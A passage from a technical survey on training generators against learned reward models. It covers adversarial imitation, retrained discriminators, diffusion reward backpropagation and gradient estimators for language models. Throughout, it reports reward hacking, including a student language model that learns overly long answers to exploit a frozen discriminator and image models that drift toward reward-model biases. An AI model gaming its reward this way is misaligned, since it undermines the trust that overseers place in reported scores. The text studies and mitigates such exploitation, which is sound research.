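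GAIL updates its policy with TRPO (trust region policy optimization), a score-function method that limits how far the policy moves in each step. The update uses the discriminator's output but not its gradient with respect to the action, so a policy and a discriminator can be trained against each other without that gradient.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of demonstration data, while behavioural cloning, which trains the policy to copy the expert's actions directly, never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. On an arm-reaching task, behavioural cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL also needed about as many trials in the environment as TRPO had needed to train the expert from the true reward.

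A discriminator's ratings depend on the generator it was trained against, so they make a poor permanent reward. In *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) show how to remove this dependence when the generator can compute the probability density of its own outputs, p_g(x). The best discriminator's log-odds are log p_data(x) − log p_g(x). If the generator supplies log p_g(x), the discriminator only has to learn log p_data(x). They model p_data(x) as proportional to exp(−c(x)), where c(x) is a learned cost, so more likely demonstrations have lower costs.

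With this change, the best cost function is the same for every generator. For the operator's torques it is (x − 3)²/2, which is lowest at 3, so it remains a sensible target even when frozen. The complete discriminator, when frozen, pushed the generator past 3 because it also contained the old generator's density.

Finn and colleagues prove that this kind of GAN is equivalent to an existing method of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward or cost from demonstrated behaviour. The generator's loss becomes the average cost minus the entropy of its outputs, which is SAC's objective with a temperature of 1. The proof concerns the best possible cost function, but a network fitted to a limited number of examples can be wrong about outputs that neither the demonstrator nor the generator has produced.

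### Reward models that keep retraining

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 bring this game to language, image and music models by retraining the reward model as the policy changes. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of how retraining affects exploitation of the reward model. Its method, GAD, trains a small student language model to imitate GPT-5-Chat using only GPT-5-Chat's written answers. A discriminator learns to score GPT-5-Chat's answers above the student's, and the score it gives the student's answer is the student's reward.

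In one version, the discriminator was trained on the answers of a fixed student and then frozen. After about 300 steps, the new student was exploiting it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far from GPT-5-Chat's style. When the discriminator kept training alongside the student, no such exploitation appeared over thousands of steps. Both versions used GRPO because gradients can't pass through the sampling of words, so the student found the frozen discriminator's errors without using its gradient.

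On held-out chat prompts, the score of a student with 7 billion parameters also rose, from 48.7 to 50.8, compared with 49.2 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers. But Ye and colleagues chose checkpoints that had high GPT-4o scores and answers of acceptable length, and GPT-4o also judged the final results. This selection may hide some drift toward long answers.

The discriminator has to be retrained often enough to keep pace with the policy. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses several discriminator updates per policy update, because a single one can leave the reward noisy and easy to exploit. But a discriminator that learns too fast may rate all of the policy's outputs so low that the differences between them carry little information. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI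 Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training the discriminator, after a warm-up, only when its recent ratings of the policy's music are high, roughly above 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Wu and colleagues trained a policy to play chords that accompany a live melody. When trained only on fixed rewards, chiefly for harmony, the policy repeated a few safe chords, even with a KL penalty. Adding the discriminator's rating to the reward restored variety without losing harmony. In simulation, removing only the discriminator's reward made the variety fall again, which is good evidence that this reward was responsible. Twelve musicians also rated the full system above an earlier one for speed of adaptation and sense of control, but the earlier system had less training data and no entropy bonus.

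A discriminator trained only on the latest outputs may also stop penalizing old faults, which the policy can then repeat. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) fills half of each GAD discriminator batch with the student's earlier answers. This raised scores, averaged over four sets of prompts, by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points, depending on the student and the judge. In one run, it also meant that the discriminator did worse than chance on new answers once instead of six times.

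Pfau and Vinyals tried a similar buffer of old images in 2016 and couldn't get correct samples even for simple distributions. The discriminator's formula suggests why. Suppose GPT-5-Chat gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, and the student already matches it. If the old answers are half A and half B, a batch with equal numbers of old and current answers contains 65% A, and the best discriminator still scores A higher than B by 0.77. Training would therefore push the student to give A more than 80% of the time. Ma and colleagues keep only recent answers, so this bias should shrink as the student changes less.

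All these discriminators reward resemblance to a reference, which limits what a generator can learn from them. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) retrain an image reward model whenever generated images score higher on average than reference images, which they treat as a sign of exploitation. A generator whose images were actually better than the references would also trigger retraining. The references came from another image model, Qwen-Image. People preferred the method's images in 70% of comparisons with a version that used a fixed reward model, but Mao and colleagues report that some of the original reward model's biases remained, including a tendency to sacrifice image quality.

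Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, judge answers by whether they seem to exploit the reward model, not by resemblance. They first train a policy to exploit a frozen reward model, and train a second network, the auditor, to recognize the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. They then use the auditor to reduce the reward for suspicious answers while training the real policy. An auditor trained in one domain also helped suppress exploits in others, but its protection still depends on which exploits the first policy found.

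## How are diffusion models trained by reward backpropagation, and what goes wrong?

Reward backpropagation trains a diffusion model by backpropagating the gradient of a reward model's score from the finished image through the denoising steps that produced it. This raises the score much faster than score-function training does. But the reward model is normally frozen, so its errors remain, and with enough training the images drift toward features it scores too highly, such as saturated colours, overly smooth surfaces or a single repeated style.

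### Denoising as a chain of differentiable steps

A diffusion model predicts the noise in a noisy image. To make a new image, the sampling software starts from pure noise, x_T, and applies the model T times, often 50. With the common DDIM sampler, each step first estimates the clean image by removing all the predicted noise:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − σₜ ε(xₜ; θ)) / αₜ

It then puts a smaller amount of that noise back:

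xₜ₋₁ = αₜ₋₁ x̂₀ + σₜ₋₁ ε(xₜ; θ)

Here ε(xₜ; θ) is the predicted noise, θ stands for the model's weights, and αₜ and σₜ are fixed numbers that set the proportions of image and noise at step t. The model also receives the prompt and the step number. The last step gives the finished image x₀, which the reward model scores as r(x₀). Most of the early experiments used Stable Diffusion, which denoises a compressed image and then decodes the result into pixels, so the gradient also passes through the decoder.

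DDIM draws random noise only at the start, so the image is a differentiable function of that noise and the weights, as the pathwise estimate requires. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) treat the whole denoising chain as a policy that acts once, with the prompt and starting noise as the state and the image as the action. *VARD* (2025) likens this kind of training to the deterministic policy gradient, with the reward model in place of the critic.

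The same weights act at every step, so the chain rule gives one term per step:

∇r = Σₜ ∇xₜ₋₁ · ∂r/∂xₜ₋₁, for t = 1 to T

In each term, ∇xₜ₋₁ is the effect of the weights on that step's output with its input held fixed, and ∂r/∂xₜ₋₁ is the effect of that output on the final score. Backpropagation computes the second factor by starting at the finished image and multiplying by one more derivative, ∂xₜ₋₁/∂xₜ, for each earlier step. Control theorists call this factor the adjoint. Adjoint matching (Domingo-Enrich et al., 2024) is named after it and treats fine-tuning diffusion and flow models as a stochastic optimal control problem.

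These repeated multiplications can make the gradient unstable. Suppose an image is a single number and each of 50 steps computes xₜ₋₁ = 1.1xₜ + θ. Raising θ by a small amount at only the last step raises x₀ by the same amount. Making the same change at only the first step has about 107 times the effect, because each of the 49 later steps multiplies it by 1.1. If the factor were 0.9 instead, the change at the first step would have about 0.006 times the effect of the change at the last step.

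### Why memory grows with the chain

Differentiating a step requires the values that every layer computed in that step. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that ordinary training of Stable Diffusion on one image takes about 20 gigabytes of memory, so 50 chained steps would need about a terabyte. Two techniques reduced this to 15 gigabytes.

The first is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrix W of a layer and trains a small addition to it. For an input x, the layer computes

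Wx + BAx

where A and B are thin matrices that together hold far fewer numbers than W. Training then adjusts 800,000 parameters instead of 800 million, which halved the memory. The second technique, gradient checkpointing, stores only some of the intermediate values and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. It cut the remaining 500 gigabytes or so to 15, at the cost of roughly doubling the computation per training step.

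### Where each method cuts the chain

Most methods also shorten the chain by not backpropagating through the early steps, as *ImageReFL* (2025) explains. They differ in where they stop the gradient.

*ImageReward* (2023) introduced a reward model of the same name, fitted to about 137,000 human comparisons, and a training method called ReFL. ReFL runs the sampler without gradients to a randomly chosen step among the last 10 of 40. It then estimates the clean image in one jump, scores it and backpropagates the score through only that jump. The range was chosen because, in a test, the scores of such estimates clearly separated good images from bad ones only after step 30. Up to step 15, every image scored low. Using the last step every time made training very unstable. ReFL also keeps training on ordinary captioned images to slow overfitting to the reward.

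*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, which first backpropagated the reward through all 50 sampling steps and then through only the last K. The reward was HPSv2, a model trained on human choices between images. Stable Diffusion scored 0.270 before fine-tuning, 0.303 after training through all 50 steps, 0.343 through the last ten and 0.347 through the last step alone. The gradients grew sharply with K, and beyond 30 steps they were almost at right angles to the last-step gradient. Limiting their size improved training through all 50 steps, but the results were still worse than with fewer steps. A lower-variance version, DRaFT-LV, adds fresh noise to the finished image twice, removes it in one step each time and sums the reward gradients. It learned about twice as fast as training through the last step alone and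 reached 0.354.

Training only the last step still changes the whole image, because every step uses the same weights. Clark and colleagues found that using the trained adapter for only the last two steps changed the image little, and that substantial changes required using it for at least 10 to 20 steps.

In AlignProp, Prabhudesai and colleagues backpropagate through a random number of denoising steps, between 0 and 50, at each update. A fixed cut-off biases training toward what the late steps control, and randomizing it reduces that bias. They switched off the trained adapter over different ranges of steps and found that early steps mainly affect content, while late steps mainly affect fine detail.

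Training on video multiplies the memory needed by the number of frames. **VADER**, introduced in *Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients* (Prabhudesai, Mendonca and colleagues, 2024), differentiates one denoising step and decodes only a random selection of frames, so training can fit on one 16-gigabyte graphics card. *PISA Experiments* (2025), which uses videos of falling objects, backpropagates through every denoising step. Its rewards compare the objects' position, motion and depth, as measured by other networks, with those in a reference video.

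Studies disagree about how well it works to backpropagate through only the last denoising step. AlignProp scored 2.91 on HPSv2 with one step and 3.30 with random truncation, compared with 2.74 for Stable Diffusion. In the DRaFT experiments, Clark and colleagues found one step nearly the best choice, while *ImageReward* found it unstable. Different training settings may explain the conflict. The AlignProp and DRaFT comparisons also used a learned score to judge the number of steps, and a higher score need not mean better images.

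Clark and colleagues also tried a deterministic policy gradient, treating each denoising step as an action and adapting the critic from the reward model. This worked better than differentiating through the full denoising chain, but not better than the shortened versions. The critic predicted the final score poorly at the early, noisy steps.

### How much faster it learns

The early studies compared these methods with DDPO, the score-function method for diffusion models. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT raised the score of an aesthetic predictor more than 200 times faster than DDPO did. AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO needed about 23 hours on the same four graphics cards.

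For video, VADER raised the aesthetic score on new prompts from 4.49 to 7.12, while DDPO reached 4.52. The gap after 100 training steps was larger at higher video resolutions. Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute this to the amount of feedback, since a reward gradient has a value for every pixel of every frame, while DDPO uses one number for the whole video. This fits the earlier result that the noise of score-function estimates grows with dimension.

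The speed advantage in these 2023 and 2024 results persists with newer generators. In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev, a flow model that, like a diffusion model, turns noise into an image through differentiable steps. Training took 16 GPU-hours with ReFL and 24 with DRaFT-LV, compared with 480 with DanceGRPO, a score-function method.

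The speed depends on having a differentiable reward. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that if the reward comes from a physical simulation, for example, engineers must first fit a differentiable model to it, even though they can already measure it accurately. LaSRO takes this approach, learning a substitute reward on the generator's compressed images. According to *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), LaSRO outperformed DDPO and other baselines when fine-tuning a two-step generator.

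Faster learning has often produced images that people prefer. Raters chose ReFL's images over the original Stable Diffusion's in 59% of comparisons. In 500 responses, raters preferred the quality of AlignProp's images to Stable Diffusion's 79% of the time and to DDPO's 82% of the time. Raters also preferred the quality of VADER's videos to the original model's 79% of the time, but in only 100 responses. Problems arise with further training, or when the generator is already better than the images used to train the reward model.

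### What over-optimization looks like

With the aesthetic predictor as the reward, DRaFT's images improved at first and then became nearly identical. AlignProp collapsed faster when the gradient passed through all the denoising steps, and within two epochs the model produced the same image for every prompt. Both findings come from the researchers' own inspection of the images, in which the repetition was obvious.

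Other rewards caused different visible faults. Training on HPSv2 made images more colourful and less photorealistic. A model trained on several rewards added detail even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. Training on CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text, raised the CLIP score, but image quality fell.

Clark and colleagues also trained a generator to make images that are hard to compress, using a differentiable version of the JPEG algorithm. Too much of this training filled the images with high-frequency texture and produced an octopus with more than eight arms. The reward didn't use a learned model, so this failure came from a poor choice of objective, and more accurate gradients would not have prevented it.

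In an experiment more directly comparable to adversarial examples, they trained the generator to respond to prompts such as "mouse" with images that an image classifier would label as cats. The resulting images kept the shape of a mouse but had cat-like textures. These changes were plain to see, whereas an ordinary adversarial attack can change a label with pixel changes that people hardly notice. One likely reason is that the generator has to produce the change through weights that it shares across all its images, and it can already produce fur textures.

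A visible change doesn't rule out imperceptible exploitation. If an image has both a visible gloss and a faint pattern that raises the score, a viewer will notice only the gloss. Separating their effects would require a test, such as removing fine detail too faint to see and checking whether the score falls.

VADER is a less clear-cut case. With an action classifier as the reward, training on "a person eating donuts" added colours and sprinkles to the donut, which made it easier to distinguish from cookies, which belong to another of the classifier's categories. The video matched the prompt better, but the classifier's categories had also influenced the donut's appearance. Prabhudesai and colleagues truncated backpropagation partly to prevent over-optimization, which they did not measure.

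### Held-out rewards can miss what people see

A common check is to train on one reward model and evaluate on another. When Clark and colleagues trained on PickScore, another model of human preferences, the score on the held-out model, HPSv2, rose from 0.270 to 0.288. This was about a quarter of the gain from training on HPSv2 directly, so some of the improvement transferred. But both reward models are fine-tuned from the same CLIP network, so they may share its errors.

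Shen and colleagues ran a stronger test because they also used human raters. They used several methods to train FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1, an updated version of HPSv2. Five trained annotators then rated the images for each of 500 prompts on a four-level scale, and the last two columns give the percentage rated excellent. Shen and colleagues developed two of the methods, Direct-Align and SRPO, which are explained below. GenEval measures how well images follow prompts.

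| Model | HPSv2.1 (training reward) | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval | Excellent realism | Excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1-dev | 0.289 | 22.67 | 1.115 | 0.678 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 1.195 | 0.656 | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 22.93 | 1.178 | 0.636 | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 23.03 | 1.223 | 0.668 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 23.04 | 1.118 | 0.665 | 38.9% | 29.4% |

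ReFL raised scores on the training reward and on both held-out reward models, PickScore and ImageReward, yet people rated its images worse than the original model's. Its GenEval score fell, which suggests that checking something concrete, such as whether the right objects appear, can be more informative than using another preference model. DRaFT-LV's overall human rating also fell, but the difference is small enough to be noise.

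Shen and colleagues trained the ReFL and DRaFT-LV versions themselves, so better settings might have done less harm. Still, these results contrast with ReFL's success on Stable Diffusion in 2023. The difference may be partly because FLUX is a better generator. The reward models were trained mostly on images from older generators, and their scores can be a poor guide for better images.

The failures also match known biases in the reward models. Shen and colleagues report that HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore purple ones and ImageReward overexposed areas, and that such models tend to score smooth images with little detail higher. DanceGRPO also reduced realism in this experiment, although it uses only the reward scores, so biases like these can cause harm without a reward gradient.

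### Choosing which steps receive the gradient

The late denoising steps mostly set colour and texture, where many of these biases lie, so differentiating only those steps makes the biases easy for the generator to exploit. Shen and colleagues tested this with PickScore as the reward, training on the noisiest quarter of the noise levels, the least noisy quarter (the late steps), or all of them. For each of 200 prompts, annotators compared the three resulting images and marked the worst one as "hacked" if it was too saturated, too smooth or short of detail. The hacking rate was significantly higher with training on the late steps alone, and still considerable with training on all steps. Because the annotators picked the worst of three, the test ranks the options but does not measure how often each one fails.

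Training the early steps is difficult because a one-jump estimate from a very noisy image is blurry, and the reward model's score for it means little. Direct-Align avoids this problem by adding noise that it already knows:

1. The current generator makes a finished image, without gradients.
2. The algorithm adds a known noise sample ε to the image, which places it at a chosen step t.
3. The generator predicts and removes a small part of the noise, and the algorithm subtracts the rest exactly.
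4. The reward model scores the recovered image, and the gradient passes back through the generator's small part.

In symbols, the reward model scores

(xₜ − Δσ ε(xₜ; θ) − (σₜ − Δσ) ε) / αₜ

where Δσ is the amount of noise that the generator removes. If its prediction is perfect, the result is exactly the original image. Even with 95% noise, the recovered image kept its coarse structure. The reward model can therefore judge something close to a finished image at almost any step, with no long chain to differentiate. Direct-Align also gives late steps less weight.

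Yet raters still judged Direct-Align's images less realistic than the original's. Access to the early steps didn't fix the reward model's biases.

### Subtracting the reward model's bias

SRPO, short for semantic relative preference optimization, adds a change to the reward. The reward model scores the same image twice, once with a desirable description such as "realistic" added to the prompt and once with an undesirable one. The training reward is the difference:

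r = f(x) · (C₁ − C₂)

Here f(x) is the reward model's encoding of the image, and C₁ and C₂ are its encodings of the two texts. Suppose an image scores 0.30 with the first text and 0.28 with the second, and a red tint adds 0.03 to both. The difference stays at 0.02, so training does not push the generator to add the tint. Only preferences that depend on the added words can still affect the generator.

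The table suggests that this change accounts for most of SRPO's success, since raters scored Direct-Align far lower without it. SRPO also left the HPSv2.1 score unchanged at 0.289, while the share of images rated excellent overall rose from 5.3% to 29.4%. The added words help explain the gain in realism, because they described much the same quality that the raters scored. They explain less of the gain in aesthetic ratings, from 9.8% to 40.5%.

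SRPO depends on how well the reward model has learned the words. It worked well for "painting", the most frequent of these words in the reward model's training data. For the rarer "cyberpunk", it produced grid-like artefacts, and most ratings were similar to the original model's.

### Weakening the adapter and stopping early

LoRA offers a simple remedy because the trained change is separate from the original weights. Multiplying it by a number s between 0 and 1,

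Wx + sBAx

moves the generator part of the way back to its original state without retraining. Clark and colleagues compared this with stopping early and with a KL penalty, which for a diffusion model becomes a penalty on the squared difference between the new and original noise predictions. They trained on HPSv2 and used PickScore as the held-out reward. Scaling the adapter gave the best trade-off between the two, and for their largest model they chose s = 0.75.

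The comparison applied the KL penalty only at the last denoising step, so a penalty on every step might have done better. It also included no human ratings, only a held-out reward of the kind that failed to detect ReFL's decline on FLUX. Scaling and early stopping are still convenient because engineers can try many settings on a single training run, whereas each KL penalty strength requires a new run.

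Lost diversity was harder to restore. Clark and colleagues randomly switched off up to 95% of the units in the aesthetic predictor during training, but the images still became more alike. Adding a reward for differences between images in the same batch increased variety, but it lowered the aesthetic score and could make the images overly stylized.

### Does rewarding every step equally cause shortcuts?

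In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that "backpropagating" the final reward to all denoising steps encourages reward hacking. They use the word differently from the studies above. The score-function methods they criticize, such as DDPO, copy the finished image's score to every step and use it to weight that step's update, without using the reward model's gradient.

They argue that the generation steps serve different purposes. They prove that, for a perfectly trained model, uncertainty about the final image falls steadily during generation. Early on, the image is mostly noise, and a step's effect on the final score is hard to identify. Near the end, the content is settled, and further training mainly exaggerates details. They argue that giving every step the same score ignores these differences and trains the generator to take shortcuts.

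The SGPO method therefore uses three rewards. In the early steps, it rewards moving away from the starting noise. In the middle steps, it uses the preference score plus an exploration bonus. In the late steps, it rewards staying close to the original model's image. The boundaries between these stages depend on the noise level and on how quickly the image's match to the prompt is changing.

To test for reward hacking, they trained Stable Diffusion with each of seven methods, including SGPO, until the aesthetic scores were close to 6.0. They then compared the images with those of the original model on 12 other measures of preference, fidelity, diversity and richness. SGPO came first or second among the trained versions on all 12. On a standard measure of image diversity, the original scored 0.646, SGPO 0.653 and DDPO 0.601. In a user study, people also preferred SGPO's images to those of DDPO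 and Flow-GRPO.

This is good evidence that SGPO reduces over-optimization, but weaker evidence that copying the final score to every step caused the over-optimization. When the only reward comes at the end, the total reward still to come is the same at every step, so the score-function formula requires giving each step that score. This makes the gradient estimate noisy without changing its average. But SGPO changes the objective, and its late-stage reward directly discourages drift from the original model.

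Their ablation supports the same conclusion. With PickScore as the training reward, a version with a fixed exploration reward at every step reached an aesthetic score of 5.67 and a CLIP score of 0.241. A version with only the middle-stage reward scored about the same, at 5.73 and 0.239. The full method scored higher on both, at 5.81 and 0.244.

The argument about copied scores doesn't apply directly to reward backpropagation, because the chain rule already gives each step its own derivative. The warning about late steps does apply, and it agrees with Shen and colleagues' hacking test. *Do Less, Achieve More* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea further in score-function training by updating only the middle steps. The updates start once the image's match to the prompt has stabilized and stop when the reward no longer improves much from one step to the next.

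## Why are language models trained with score-function gradients?

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each token is a discrete choice, so a small change in the model's weights either leaves the text the same or replaces one token with another. This means no gradient can pass from the reward back through the text to the weights. Score-function training doesn't need that gradient, because it uses only the text's probability and its reward. Researchers can restore a gradient by replacing tokens with blends of tokens, but the reward model's gradient then depends on its output for inputs that the language model never writes.

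### A choice between three tokens

Suppose a model must answer with a single token, which can be A, B or C. The network outputs one number per token, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Say the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The reward is 1 for A and 0 for B or C, so the expected reward J is 0.5.

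With three tokens, J is easy to differentiate exactly. If token j has probability pⱼ and reward rⱼ, the derivative of J with respect to its logit is

pⱼ(rⱼ − J)

This gives 0.25 for A, −0.15 for B and −0.10 for C. Training should raise A's logit and lower the other two.

The pathwise method requires writing the choice as a function of the probabilities and independent noise. Let u be a random number between 0 and 1. The model chooses A if u is below 0.5, B if u is between 0.5 and 0.8, and C otherwise. If u is 0.62, the model chooses B, and it still chooses B after any small enough change to the logits. The reward stays the same too, so its derivative is zero. This holds for every u except the boundaries, 0.5 and 0.8, so the pathwise estimate is zero, as it was for the step function in the robotics example. In *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models*, Gourevitch, Durmus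 and colleagues (2026) explain that rewriting a discrete choice this way typically produces such a piecewise-constant function, whatever the noise.

The score-function estimate multiplies the reward by the derivative of the chosen token's log-probability. For the logits of A, B and C, choosing A gives 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. Choosing B or C gives zero because the reward is zero. Since the model chooses A half the time, the average is exactly 0.25, −0.15 and −0.10. If the expected reward is subtracted as a baseline, choosing B or C also contributes. Choosing B then gives 0.25, −0.35 and 0.10, and the estimate for A's logit is 0.25 whichever token the model chooses.

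### Scoring a blend of tokens

A network doesn't read tokens directly. It looks up each token's embedding, which is a list of numbers, and software can average such lists. One way to avoid sampling is to give the reward model the blend

0.5 × A's embedding + 0.3 × B's embedding + 0.2 × C's embedding

The blend changes smoothly with the logits, so we can backpropagate the reward model's gradient through the blend to the logits. If the reward model is linear in the embedding, the blend's score is the probability-weighted average of the three tokens' scores. That average is J, so the gradient is again 0.25, −0.15 and −0.10.

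Real reward models are deep networks and are not linear. To see what can go wrong, suppose each embedding has three coordinates, with a 1 in the token's own place and 0 elsewhere. The coordinates of a blend, a, b and c, are then the weights of the three tokens. Compare two reward models:

f₁ = a

f₂ = a + 5bc

Both functions score A at 1 and B and C at 0, because b and c are never both positive for a real token. But f₁ scores the blend at 0.5 and f₂ at 0.8. The gradient through f₂ is −0.05 for A, −0.03 for B and 0.08 for C, so it makes A less likely although A is the only token with a positive reward. Repeated small steps along this gradient lead to an even blend of B and C, which f₂ scores at 1.25. The model then writes either B or C and gets a reward of 0.

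Gourevitch and colleagues note that the true gradient depends only on the scores of real tokens. Two reward functions can give every real token the same score and still have different slopes between tokens. If engineers fit a reward model only to real text, the data don't directly constrain its scores for blends of tokens.

### Gumbel-softmax and straight-through estimates

Two refinements keep the random choice and stay closer to real tokens. The first, the Gumbel-softmax, starts from an exact way to sample. Add independent noise from the Gumbel distribution to every logit, and choose the token with the highest total. This picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. The Gumbel-softmax then replaces "choose the highest" with a softmax at temperature τ. With logit zⱼ and noise gⱼ, the weight of token j is

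exp((zⱼ + gⱼ)/τ) / Σᵢ exp((zᵢ + gᵢ)/τ)

Suppose the noise values for A, B and C are 0.2, 1.0 and 0.1, and the logits are the logarithms of the probabilities above. B has the highest sum of logit and noise. At τ = 1 the weights are 0.37, 0.50 and 0.13, and at τ = 0.1 they are 0.05, 0.95 and almost 0. A low temperature therefore makes the blend close to a real token, but it also makes the slope nearly zero for most noise values and very steep when two tokens almost tie, much like the steep ramps in contact simulators. A high temperature gives smoother gradients, but for an objective that blends the tokens more heavily.

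The second refinement is the straight-through estimate. The forward pass uses the sampled token, so the reward model scores real text. The backward pass takes the reward model's slope at that token and treats the sample as if it were a smooth function of the logits. The ambiguity remains, because the slope at a real token still depends on how the reward model scores nearby blends. With f₂, the average of the simplest version of the estimate is (−0.05, −0.03, 0.08), which points in the same wrong direction as before.

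| How training computes the gradient | Logit A | Logit B | Logit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| Score function, on average | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| Pathwise, through the sampled token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blend, with f₁ | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| Blend, with f₂ | −0.05 | −0.03 | 0.08 |
| Straight-through, with f₂, on average | −0.05 | −0.03 | 0.08 |

According to Gourevitch and colleagues, the straight-through estimate is unbiased when the score is linear, and a later version, ReinMax, is unbiased when the score is quadratic. ReinMax would therefore recover the exact gradient for f₂, but a deep reward model is neither linear nor quadratic.

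Their own method, ReDGE, replaces the Gumbel noise with a short diffusion process that turns Gaussian noise into an approximate token. They prove that its gradient also vanishes as the last step approaches exact sampling. The method still works well when the score is meaningful for blends of tokens. In one test, they steered a weak Sudoku model with a formula that counts how often each digit appears in every row, column and block. The formula gives blends reasonable scores because a half-weight on a digit counts as half a digit. The share of solved puzzles rose from about 1% to 89%.

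Researchers training text GANs faced the same choice of gradient in 2016. SeqGAN, by Lantao Yu and colleagues, used the discriminator's rating as a reward and trained the generator with REINFORCE. It rated an unfinished sentence by completing it several times and averaging the ratings. Kusner and Hernández-Lobato instead used the Gumbel-softmax to pass the discriminator's gradient into a sequence generator.

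### Obstacles in longer texts

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁸⁸ possible 64-token answers, so nobody can compute the exact gradient by scoring each one. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem in its survey of REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO. Score-function training instead estimates the gradient by averaging over sampled answers.

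Blends also avoid the sum, but they require the policy and the reward model to share a vocabulary. If the policy treats "unhappy" as one token and the reward model splits it into "un" and "happy", a weight of 0.3 on the policy's token has no obvious counterpart in the reward model. Finished text avoids this problem because the reward model can split it into its own tokens.

Memory is another obstacle to pathwise updates. A score-function update needs a backward pass only through the policy, and because the text is already fixed, the network can process all its positions in parallel. A pathwise update must go back through the reward model and then through every generation step in order. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski et al., 2025) reports that the resources needed for full backpropagation limited Coconut, an earlier method for reasoning in continuous vectors, to six reasoning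 steps.

Many rewards are not differentiable. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes the usual rewards for mathematics and code, in which a program compares the final answer with the correct one or runs unit tests on the generated code. A pathwise method would need a learned, differentiable substitute for such a reward, and the substitute would have its own errors. The programs also make mistakes, such as misreading a correct answer, but a score-function method can use their output directly.

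Finally, a blend of tokens is an unfamiliar input for a reward model trained on text. The policy has the same problem, because its own earlier blends become its input. Butt and colleagues cite evidence that language models given blends rely mostly on the most probable token in each, which makes the result close to ordinary text generated without random sampling.

### GRADE on movie reviews

Nel (2026), in *GRADE*, trained a language model by backpropagating a reward model's score through its generated text. The recommended version, GRADE-STE, combines the Gumbel-softmax with the straight-through estimate. Each training step has four parts:

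1. At each position, the policy adds Gumbel noise to its logits and computes the blend of tokens.
2. The forward pass uses the highest-weighted token, whose embedding becomes the policy's next input.
3. The reward model scores the finished text.
4. The gradient flows back through the reward model and the blends into the policy, with a KL penalty.

The task was to continue a movie review in a positive tone, using at most 64 tokens. The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained through a low-rank adapter. The reward model had the same architecture and vocabulary, with a classifier trained on 5,000 reviews. To save memory, Nel kept only the 256 most likely tokens at each position and used gradient checkpointing. Training ran for 250 steps, and the final test used prompts from 25,000 unseen reviews.

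| Method | Average test reward | Standard deviation of the gradient | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE-STE | 0.763 | 0.003 | About 2 hours |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.050 | About 1 hour |
| GRADE without straight-through | 0.590 | 68.44 | About 2 hours |
| PPO | 0.510 | Not reported | About 1.5 hours |

These results show that the method can raise a learned score on short texts, but not that the texts were better, because the reward model used in training also supplied the test scores. Testing on new prompts shows whether the policy's behaviour carries over to other reviews, but not whether it exploits the reward model's errors. The evaluation included no human ratings or measure of fluency. GRADE-STE also moved furthest from the original model, with a KL divergence of about 10 to 12. Nel interprets this as a sign of more substantial learning, but over-optimization could also cause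 it.

The baselines are another weakness. All methods used the same learning rate, and REINFORCE's policy stayed almost identical to the original model, so it may have needed a higher learning rate or more steps. Nel did not test GRPO or RLOO, both common choices for language models. The significance tests compare rewards from the end of training, so they don't measure how much results would vary between repeated runs.

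Nel emphasizes that GRADE-STE's gradient variance was 14 times lower than REINFORCE's, but 14 is the ratio of the standard deviations. A gradient with low variance can also be consistently wrong, as with f₂. Nel sketches a proof that the Gumbel-softmax estimate never has a higher variance than the score-function estimate under "mild" conditions on the reward. But in the experiment, the plain Gumbel-softmax version had a standard deviation more than 1,000 times REINFORCE's, with occasional exploding gradients, so those conditions evidently don't hold for a long chain through a language model.

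### DNA and protein design

Biological sequences avoid several of these obstacles. DNA has only four letters, so a blend needs four weights per position, and the generator and the reward model can easily share an alphabet.

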